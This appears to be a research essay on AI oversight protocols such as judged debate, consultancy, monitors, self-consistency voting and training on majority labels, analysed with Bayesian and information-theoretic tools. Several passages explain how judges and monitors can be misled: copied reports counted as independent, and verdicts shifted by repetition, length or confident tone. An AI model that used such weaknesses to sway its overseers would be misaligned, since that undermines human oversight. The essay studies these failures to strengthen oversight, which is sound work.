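# Which AI oversight protocols add information, and which only rearrange existing beliefs

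## What it means for an oversight procedure to add information

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure in which an overseer uses people or AI systems to judge what another AI system says or does. The overseer is the person or institution that has to rely on the result. Developers want such procedures because AI systems' work becomes too hard to inspect directly as tasks grow. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous agent with a loosely worded data-analysis assignment, whose full output even an expert would struggle to evaluate. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weak overseer can supervise a stronger system.

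Most protocols have a judge, the person or model that gives the verdict, and they differ in what the judge sees. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers. In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. A critic points out faults in an answer, and a monitor reviews another model's actions or reasoning for signs of trouble. Without a judge, an overseer can ask one model the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer, or let several models read and revise one another's answers. Human feedback is used earlier, during training, when people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model on their ratings. The models are nearly always language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to assign probabilities to what comes next.

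All of these procedures produce more text or more verdicts, and many make the judge more confident, but they don't necessarily tell the overseer anything new. A second opinion may contain a fact the overseer lacked, or it may repeat the first opinion in different words. Long-established tools from probability theory and information theory can distinguish these cases, and one small example shows how most of them work.

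### Expected belief does not move

An overseer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a model's answer is correct. A checker then reports either "correct" or "incorrect", and its report is right 80% of the time whether or not the answer is correct. By Bayes' theorem, the overseer's belief rises to 0.8 after "correct" and falls to 0.2 after "incorrect". (The 0.8 is 0.5 × 0.8 divided by the sum of 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2.) Before the report arrives, the overseer considers the two reports equally likely, so the average of the two possible updated beliefs is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as the starting belief.

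The balance does not depend on these numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the general rule its popular name: a coherent reasoner's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after seeing the evidence. The underlying law is much older. Textbooks know it as the law of total expectation, and the proof takes one line. Write R for the report, let r run over the forms the report can take, and let E stand for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Then

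E( P(H | R) ) = Σ P(r) × P(H | r) = Σ P(H and r) = P(H).

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their accusers. The accusers took either a bad life or a good one as proof of a woman's guilt, since they believed witches pretend to be good. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against her. This reasoning is invalid because if every possible observation would raise a belief, the belief should have been higher before anyone looked.

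The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who watches a monitor. Suppose the overseer is 90% confident that a model is safe and expects the monitor to stay silent 95% of the time. If silence raises that confidence to 92%, then an alarm must lower it to 52%, since 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90. An overseer who becomes more confident after silence but plans to explain away alarms has inconsistent beliefs.

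Over a series of checks, a coherent reasoner's beliefs form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, where no betting system produces an expected profit. Similarly, an overseer cannot shift the expected belief in a chosen direction by adding rounds, reordering the witnesses or stopping when the results look favorable, as long as beliefs stay between 0 and 1 and the reasoner takes every report into account.

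### Why a check is still worth making

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a reasoner should gather evidence if they expect to end up, on average, with the same belief in each hypothesis. The statistician I. J. Good replied that anyone who has to act on a belief can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Fernandez (2019), in *The Principle of Predicted Improvement*, accepted that answer but wanted one that didn't depend on action, and conjectured an inequality that Mark Sellke then proved. Under this inequality, the reasoner's belief in *whichever hypothesis is true* goes up on average, even though their average belief in each named hypothesis stays the same.

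Both statements hold because they average over different cases. The overseer averages over cases where the answer is right and cases where it is wrong, and so expects the checker to return "correct" 50% of the time. Someone who already knows that H is true averages only over cases where it is true, in which the checker returns "correct" 80% of the time. The overseer's average belief in H is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5. This rise of 0.18 is the gain toward the truth, which is the average rise in belief in the correct answer, as measured by someone who knows which answer is correct. If H is false, the overseer's belief in it falls to 0.32 on average. The overseer considers the two cases equally likely, so the average over both is still 0.5.

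A general formula follows in three steps. Write q for the belief after the report, so that q(r) = P(H | r). By Bayes' theorem, a report r turns up in worlds where H is true with probability P(r | H) = P(r) × q(r) / P(H). Averaging q with these weights gives

E(q | H) = Σ P(r) × q(r)² / P(H) = E(q²) / P(H).

The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average, and conservation of expected evidence fixes the average of q at P(H). So

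E(q | H) = P(H) + Var(q) / P(H).

In the example, q is 0.3 above or below 0.5, so its variance is 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. Since a variance is never negative, the belief of a calibrated reasoner (one whose 80% beliefs come true 80% of the time) never moves away from the truth on average, and it moves toward the truth whenever the report can change it. The formula also shows that a check's value depends on how far it can move the overseer's belief in either direction. If a check has no chance of lowering the belief, it can't raise it either.

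Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved the inequality for any finite number of hypotheses and then more generally. They credit the idea to a 1965 article by Good, who in turn credited Alan Turing. The evidence in their example is weaker than the 80% checker's. Alice thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a die is loaded, in which case it shows a five with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. If the die is loaded, a single throw shows a face other than five 80% of the time, and her belief that it is loaded falls to 0.0964, away from the truth. The other 20% of the time it shows a five, and her belief rises to 0.118. Her average belief after the throw is 0.10064, slightly above where she started. An informative check can mislead in most cases and still help on average, which is a reason to distrust conclusions from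 a handful of oversight transcripts.

From the perspective of someone who knows the truth, then, a reasoner's belief in the correct answer is a submartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at least its present value. Francetich and Kreps also show that if the reasoner starts at 0.5, the chance that their belief in the true answer is below 0.01 at any given later date is at most about 15%. Both results assume that the reasoner knows how likely each signal is under each hypothesis.

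### Bits, and a report that someone copied

Variance is one way to size up a check. Information theory offers another in mutual information, which measures how much, in bits, seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and that is where the overseer starts. A belief of 0.8 (or 0.2) leaves an uncertainty of

−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

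so the checker's report carries about 0.28 bits about whether the answer is correct.

Now suppose a second reviewer submits a report that agrees with the first. If the second reviewer copied the first report, the overseer should stay at 0.8, because the copy would have agreed whether or not the first report was right. An overseer who assumes the reports are independent will instead take the 4 to 1 odds on H from the first report and multiply them by 4 again, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a belief of 0.94. That would be correct if the two reviewers had worked separately. The reports may be identical word for word in both cases, so the overseer cannot tell from the text alone whether the second was copied.

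The theorem behind this is the data processing inequality: processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, glosses it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference" and gives a short proof. Let X be the source, Y the message, and Z anything that someone makes from Y alone. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X can be split in two ways:

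I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is zero because X and Z are independent once Y is known. The last term is never negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y). A summary, translation or eloquent defence that a model writes from the first report alone can therefore contain at most 0.28 bits of information about H, and usually contains less, because rewriting tends to lose information.

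Miscounting a copy harms a judge's performance, but not every measure shows it. The table compares judges by their average belief in the correct answer and by a logarithmic penalty, the average of −log₂ of that belief, where lower is better.

| What the judge has | Average belief in the correct answer | Average penalty (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One report | 0.68 | 0.72 |
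| Two independent reports | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| One report and one copy, taken for independent | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One report and two copies, taken for independent | 0.79 | 1.22 |

A judge who mistakes one copy of a report for independent evidence has the same average belief in the truth as a judge with two independent reports. But in the 20% of cases where the original report is wrong, the fooled judge's belief in the truth is 0.06 instead of 0.2. With two copies, the judge's average penalty exceeds 1 bit, which is worse than having no report. The gain formula doesn't apply here because it assumes a calibrated reasoner. A researcher who measures only how much belief in the right answer rose can mistake overconfidence for information.

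### Where a gain can come from

An oversight protocol still has four possible sources of gain. The most obvious is new data. The checker runs the program, opens the file or quotes a document, and the overseer learns a fact that was not available before. Debate experiments suggest that new data matters a great deal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that debate beats consultancy when the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, but does not consistently beat a judge who answers alone when the debaters have no such advantage.

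New computation can add information for a judge, although the data processing inequality seems to rule this out. Suppose the judge has to say whether 1,022,117 is prime, and has no idea. A model replies that it equals 1,009 × 1,013. The judge multiplies this out in a minute and is practically certain that the number is not prime. The reply carried zero bits in the sense used by Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, because the judge already had the number, and the number determines its factors. But Shannon's theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which no judge has.

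*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds the observer's computational limits into the definition of information. It fixes a set of prediction methods that the observer can carry out, and measures how much a message improves the best prediction available within that set. If the set contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information, but with smaller sets it can behave quite differently. The paper gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. Someone with the public key and infinite computation gets exactly as much information from the encrypted message as from the plain text, but a human reader gets almost none until somebody decrypts it.

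Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description seems safer, because the inequality still holds and usable information is a different quantity that it doesn't cover. The practical effect is large under either description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and a simple learning algorithm, with no human games to study. A literal reading of the classical theory implies that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, which misses the obvious improvement in its play.

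The factorisation is also useful for oversight because the judge can check it by multiplying the factors, even if a liar supplied them. A claim without factors that the number is not prime is only as reliable as its source's record, like the 80% checker's report. Conservation of expected evidence still applies to the judge's expectations. If a capable model has every reason to produce factors but produces none, the judge should think it more likely that the number is prime.

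Pooling private knowledge can provide more information about a question than the separate pieces provide in total. Suppose two people each toss a coin, see only their own, and want to know whether the coins match. Each person's coin carries zero bits about the answer, but the two together determine it. Xie gives a similar example in which two independent tosses carry no information about each other, but once an observer knows the total number of heads, each carries half a bit about the other on average. In oversight, one monitor might see an agent's code changes while another sees its network traffic, and the two records might be suspicious only in combination. The gain depends on the parties having different information. Copies of one model with the same prompt have no private information in this sense, and one theorem shows that their expected belief during a group discussion is a martingale,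 meaning that the discussion is not expected to shift it in either direction.

Combining judgments can average out noise even when no checker has private facts, as long as the checkers don't all make the same errors. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If they all err on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing. An independent reading is technically new data too, but it is useful to distinguish it from new facts, because repeated readings have a limit that new facts don't. With enough readings, the average settles on whatever the reader tends to answer, right or wrong.

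### A gain for whom

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an answer and the overseer assigns it 0.5. The overseer asks the model and, because the model has a good record, moves most of the way to 0.9. The overseer has gained information, but the model has not. If the overseer asks the same question twenty more times in separate conversations, the replies give a more precise estimate of the model's probability, but they give the model no reason to change it. Another overseer who had already studied how this model answers such questions might gain nothing from asking.

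A claim that a protocol adds information is incomplete unless it specifies who gains it. Finzi and colleagues explicitly define their measure relative to an observer. They give the example of a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is predictable to anyone with the secret seed but indistinguishable from noise to any realistic observer without it. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes the limiting case of relying on another's judgment, which he calls treating an advisor as a guru. This means believing roughly what you expect the advisor would believe if the advisor also had your extra evidence. An overseer who treats a model this way can learn a great deal from the model's answer, but further rounds that only restate that answer don't help the overseer correct the model's mistakes.

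### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the reasoner's beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Expecting those beliefs to move toward the truth also requires a correct model of the source. Without one, a coherent reasoner can still be misled, as the copied report shows. A judge whose belief is 0.8 and who thinks the second reviewer is independent expects agreement with probability 0.68 and disagreement with probability 0.32. Agreement would raise the belief to 0.94 and disagreement would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.8, so the judge's expectations satisfy the rule. But anyone who knows about the copying can predict with certainty that the judge's belief will rise.

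A person who expects to forget evidence has no reason to adopt now the beliefs of their less informed later self, and Elga amends the principle of deferring to one's future self for such cases. Forgetting can easily happen in practice. For example, a judge who reads a very long transcript may have forgotten the opening pages by the time of the verdict.

Mathematical questions also fit the rule poorly, but for a different reason. A perfectly coherent reasoner would already know whether 1,022,117 is prime, so the strict theory doesn't cover a judge who starts with a probability of 0.5. For such a judge, the rule is best read as a constraint on what they expect the next step of work to show.

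People and models are often not fully coherent. People tend to seek out, interpret and recall evidence in favour of what they already think, which psychologists call confirmation bias. For a language model, "belief" can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence its text expresses, and researchers have found that both can move predictably. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that changes in expressed confidence were widely predictable from the starting point. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five of a run of repeated answers before settling.

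A protocol can shift the average verdict of judges like these without supplying any information, through repetition, length or a confident tone. It can also correct a bias without adding information. Some AI judges favour an answer because of its position on the page, and an overseer can cancel much of that bias by showing them the two answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

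## Asking one model many times, or letting it reason longer

The simplest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model again. In self-consistency, a developer puts one question to a model many times, in separate conversations, and keeps the most frequent answer. The answers vary because the software running the model picks among possible continuations partly at random. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, building on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one right answer, while mistaken routes tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points over a single chain of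 thought.

Every sample comes from the same model and the same prompt, so repeated sampling adds no new data. The gain must come from averaging out noise, and an eighteenth-century theorem describes how much that can help.

### What a vote converges to

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, and they err independently. As voters are added, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it. With p at 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. With p at 0.4, the figures are 35.2% and about 2%.

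Repeated samples meet the independence condition better than human jurors do, because one conversation has no influence on the next, but they can fail the other condition. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, the model has to be right more than half the time *on the question at hand*. A good average across questions does not guarantee this. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its samples overall, with a rate of 80% on each question in one half of the set and 40% on each question in the other half. With enough samples, the vote is right on every question in the easier half and wrong on every question in the harder half. Voting then lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, although someone who applied Condorcet's theorem to the average would expect nearly 100%.

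When there are more than two answers, the right one doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a bound for this case, which they use to explain why voting does so well against group discussion. Let K be the number of possible answers, N the number of samples, and Δ the gap between the model's probability of giving the right answer and its probability of giving the closest rival. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

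P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp( −N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)² ).

The theorem assumes that the model's most frequent answer is right. Its guarantee is also weak. With three options (K = 3) and a gap of ten percentage points (Δ = 0.1), K/Δ² is 300, so the theorem applies only above 300 samples. At exactly 300, the two terms in the inner bracket cancel and the guaranteed probability is zero. A 95% guarantee takes about 2,240 samples. Choi and colleagues add a sharper version for small numbers of samples, but the probability is easy enough to calculate directly.

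The table gives the chance that the vote is right on two hypothetical questions, with ties broken at random. On the first, the model gives the right answer in 45% of its samples, one wrong answer in 35% and another in 20%. On the second, it gives the right answer in 35% of its samples, one wrong answer in 45% and another in 20%.

| Samples | Right answer has 45% | Right answer has 35% | Guarantee from the theorem (45% case) |
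| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 35% | none |
| 5 | 52% | 34% | none |
| 100 | 87% | 13% | none |
| 300 | 97% | 3% | none |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 49% |

In both cases, the vote finds the model's most frequent answer, and does so more reliably with more samples. For both questions, the leading answer gets about 45% of the votes and the runner-up about 35%, so an overseer cannot tell from the tallies alone which question is which.

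The second kind of question is common when the material is hard. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples per question from two small models released in 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average could rise even though most questions got worse because voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than the share of single samples that were right, which is often small on hard questions. Voting lowered accuracy by at most 47 points on any question, but raised it by as much as 66 or 70 points on a few.

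### What agreement tells an overseer

Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't change the model, but it shows the overseer how consistently the model gives the same answer. How useful this is depends on how often the model's consistent answers are right, which the overseer can't learn from the samples alone.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether consistent answers are more likely to be correct, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025. The answers were collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Consistency correlated with correctness in every combination of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. The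 full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers. On GPQA, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

An overseer who knows these figures and sees GPT-4.1 agree with itself on such a question should believe the answer with probability 0.52. Without counting votes, the overseer should have believed the majority answer with probability 0.48, so high agreement adds four points. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, high agreement raises the probability more, from 0.58 to 0.72. Taking more samples does not change either figure by much. An agreement rate near 80% has a standard error of about 6 points with 50 samples and about 0.6 points with 5,000. The overseer then knows the agreement rate very precisely, but still has to look up how often answers with that rate are right.

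These models are no longer current, but Ding found the same overconfidence in an exploratory check of three newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7. Ding also shuffled the answer options on GPQA and found that some of the agreement depended on where an option appeared in the list.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested the simplest explanation for why a model's wrong answers agree so well, which is that the model has a fixed preference for a particular wrong answer on each question. They estimated this preference from some runs of a question, drew independent simulated votes from it, and compared the agreement in simulated wrong majorities with the agreement in a held-back run. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Letting the preference vary from run to run more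 than accounted for the rest. For five models with publicly available weights, the fixed preference alone reproduced practically all of the agreement. Wrong votes can therefore agree without influencing one another, because each is drawn separately from probabilities that favour the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also measure how well agreement separates right majorities from wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.85. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with asking a model to state its confidence, in a small test on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence did better, scoring 0.956 and 0.937 for two models, while agreement with three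 further samples scored 0.765 and 0.790. The two models made only 17 errors in total, and the extra samples unanimously supported six of them. On 50 of the harder GPQA questions, however, Ding found that neither stated confidence nor agreement was clearly better.

Voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, so Bahuguna tested whether agreement among samples could be used to decide when to vote. The rule took eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them gave it, and otherwise held the full 64-sample vote. For Qwen, the rule used about a third fewer samples than always voting but was no more accurate (36.8% against 36.9%).

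The model's own probabilities did not help with the choice either, because a single sample's certainty mostly reflects the reasoning already written. Once Qwen had written out a chain of reasoning, it typically gave that chain's answer at least 700 million times the probability of any other option, even in samples that disagreed with the majority.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

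Developers have also used majority answers as training labels. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, does this for questions without supplied answers. The model answers each question many times, samples that match the majority earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Many of these labels are wrong. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) looked at 9,218 problems on which the model Qwen3-4B's most common answer appeared in at most 75% of eight attempts. On 28% of these problems, that answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts. On the rest, it was right only 69% of the time.

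*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward contains no more information about the true reward than the sampled answer does. This is correct but rules out very little, because a reader with unlimited computing power could tell from the question and answer alone whether the answer is right. The limit is therefore as high as it could be. The important question is how training changes the model's probabilities.

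He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked this out for a single question. Let p be the share of samples that give the majority answer, and let β be a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If a round of training ran to completion, the new share would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / ( p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p ).

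Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. If that factor is 2, an answer with 45% of the samples moves to 62%, then 77%, then 87%. Real training shifts the share in the same direction, but less per round. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. The paper proves that if the leading answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the model eventually gives the initial majority answer every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop for popular wrong answers, and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

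*TTRL* reports models that exceeded their initial majority-vote accuracy after training. In one case, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. If, as this account holds, training only made the leading answer to each question more likely, single samples could at best match the original vote, and the vote's accuracy could not have changed.

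In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain the discrepancy by looking at many questions at once. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to one set of weights. They found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a shared direction, because the same methods solve many problems, while wrong labels push in directions specific to their questions, which mostly cancel. The combined step made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 training questions where the majority answer was wrong.

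The effect reached problems outside the training set too. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on majority answers to other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. He, Zuo and colleagues saw something similar on a very small scale, although they rewarded confident answers instead of majority ones. When they trained a model on one problem at a time, in 22 of 25 cases it only became more settled on the answer it already preferred. But when they trained it on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong, its answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right.

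So training can add something that voting cannot, by carrying methods over from questions where the majority is right to questions where it is wrong. In the terms of the previous section, this is new computation. Its size in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues depends on the measure:

| Change on MATH-500 after 20 steps | Single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
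| Training on majority answers | up 23.7 points | 74.7% to 77.2% |
| Training on true answers | up 26.2 points | 74.7% to 84.5% |

Training on majority labels improves single-sample accuracy nearly as much as training on true labels, but it improves majority-vote accuracy only about a quarter as much. The model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have given by vote. An overseer who was already taking a vote over 64 samples therefore gains little accuracy, though they may save a lot of computing.

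The improvement also tends not to last. He, Zuo and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its majority answers. At first this matched or beat training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while agreement among the model's answers kept rising. Changing the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels as the main cause of such collapses, which seems to contradict the finding that wrong labels cancel. But Wilson and colleagues followed their model for only 20 steps, and errors that nearly cancel in each step could still add up over a thousand. Even over a nine-step stretch, the errors in their model accumulated slightly faster than random ones would.

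Errors also cancel only if they have nothing in common. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping about 20% of them at random left the average direction of training unchanged. But when they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, training aligned only weakly with the truth. When they flipped 31% this way, training pointed slightly away from the truth. Majority labels are therefore most dangerous where a model has the same misconception or bias across many questions, which is also where an overseer most needs an outside check.

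### Whether a change of belief is predictable

A developer can also use the extra computation for one long chain of reasoning instead of many samples, which can raise accuracy without adding new facts. In Ding's study, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the share of correct samples by about 7 points on both GPQA and AIME, compared with asking it to answer directly. But a model can also use the extra text to justify its first answer, and the result may look just as thorough.

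The Martingale Score, which He, Shirado and colleagues published in December 2025, is a test for this. It relies on the rule from the previous section that a coherent reasoner cannot predict the direction in which its belief will move. The researchers record a model's belief at the start and end of a piece of reasoning, for many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

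The score is the slope M, which is zero for a coherent reasoner, apart from sampling error. A positive score means high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model drifts toward whichever side it already favoured. If M is 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 0.9 will on average move 0.08 further upward than one that starts at 0.1.

The tests covered three kinds of question that a model could not answer from memory. The first kind was about future events and came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, based on the paper's abstract and reviews. The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of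 Llama 4. They ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to argue for its initial view. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step, and its ratings had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. These figures are per reasoning step, so the drift over a whole chain can be larger. Asking the models to think critically barely reduced the average score across all setups, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. DeepSeek R1, a model trained specifically to reason, drifted less than the others.

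The link to accuracy is clearest in forecasting, where He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and setups with a Martingale Score near 0.04, about the average, did worse. The researchers could not show the same link for paper review, which they attributed to noise in acceptance decisions.

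A positive slope is strong evidence of incoherence, partly because measurement error pushes the slope down. If the judge rates a starting belief too high, the belief will seem to fall afterwards. But the reasoning may still have been useful. If a model's first answers were too cautious, its beliefs would also become predictably more extreme, and its final beliefs could be better than its first ones. In this study, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average.

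A score of zero rules out one kind of bias, but it is even less informative about whether the reasoning helped. A reasoner that never changes its beliefs scores exactly zero. So does one that raises every belief by 0.1, because the constant in the equation absorbs the shift, even though it is predictable. A reasoner that adds random noise to its beliefs also scores about zero, while becoming less accurate.

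Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiments on belief drift illustrate the difference between coherence and accuracy. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. Each new answer followed a list of the model's own earlier answers, which contained no outside information, so a coherent reasoner's average belief should not have changed. The models' average beliefs drifted at first and then settled. Starting the list with five of the model's answers from separate conversations removed most of the drift, and further training to make early predictions match later ones reduced it again.

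These repairs made Llama's beliefs steadier but hardly more accurate. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once. Repeated answering reduced this to 50% without the five starting answers, but accuracy returned to 78% with them. The additional training left it at 77% or 78%. In many settings, though not all, the repaired probabilities better matched how often the model was right. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence is necessary for sound probabilistic reasoning but doesn't ensure it. Their main tests used bare answers rather than long chains of thought, so they provide little evidence about how beliefs develop over pages of reasoning.

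### Beliefs that improve with computing time

Reasoning without new data can bring a belief closer to the truth, even though the reasoner can't predict which way the belief will move. The earlier question of whether 1,022,117 is prime shows how. About 7% of numbers of that size are prime, so a reasoner who has done no work on this one might start at 0.07. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 finds no factor, which raises the probability to about 0.32. Each larger prime that fails to divide the number raises it further, and after 997 it is above 0.99. The next prime, 1,009, divides the number exactly, so the probability falls to zero.

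The divisions settled whether the number was prime, even though the reasoner could never predict which way the next one would move its belief on average. Each failure to find a factor raised its belief that the number was prime slightly, but there was always a small chance of finding one, which would have lowered that belief a lot.

Ordinary probability theory does not cover such a reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) provides a theory that does, treating beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the claim that day. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking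 only a limited amount of money.

This requirement forces the beliefs to improve. Suppose a quick method can recognise an endless series of true claims, but the market keeps pricing them at 50 cents. A trader who uses the method can buy each share for 50 cents and collect a dollar when the proof arrives, so the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor rules out such profits, so once the pattern is established, its prices for these claims must approach one dollar before the proofs arrive. When no quick method can find a pattern, the prices settle on the observed frequencies. For a distant digit of π that nobody has had time to compute, a share in each of the ten possible values costs about ten cents.

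Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of conservation of expected evidence. The probability a logical inductor assigns to a claim today is approximately the probability it expects to assign on a later day. Its beliefs improve with computing time, but it cannot predict whether a probability will rise or fall, just as the reasoner with the prime number could not.

The theory shows that such improvement is possible in principle, but not that a given language model achieves it. The paper's algorithm is far too slow for real problems, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no general limit on how long any particular claim will take. Nobody has shown that a language model's chain of thought satisfies the trading requirement, and the positive Martingale Scores suggest that it often does not. Even a perfectly coherent reasoner can be badly wrong if it runs out of time. For example,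 if an overseer had stopped the divisions at 997, the reasoner would have reported with more than 99% confidence that the number was prime.

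## Copies of one model discussing an answer

In group discussion, which most papers call multi-agent debate, several copies of one model read each other's answers before a vote, whereas in repeated sampling with a vote, no sample influences any other. The copies, usually called agents, first answer a question separately. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own last response and those of the other agents, and all the agents revise their answers at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, the developer takes a majority vote over the final answers. In versions that use less compute, each agent reads only a few neighbours' responses, and in centralised versions, one agent reads every response and writes the update.

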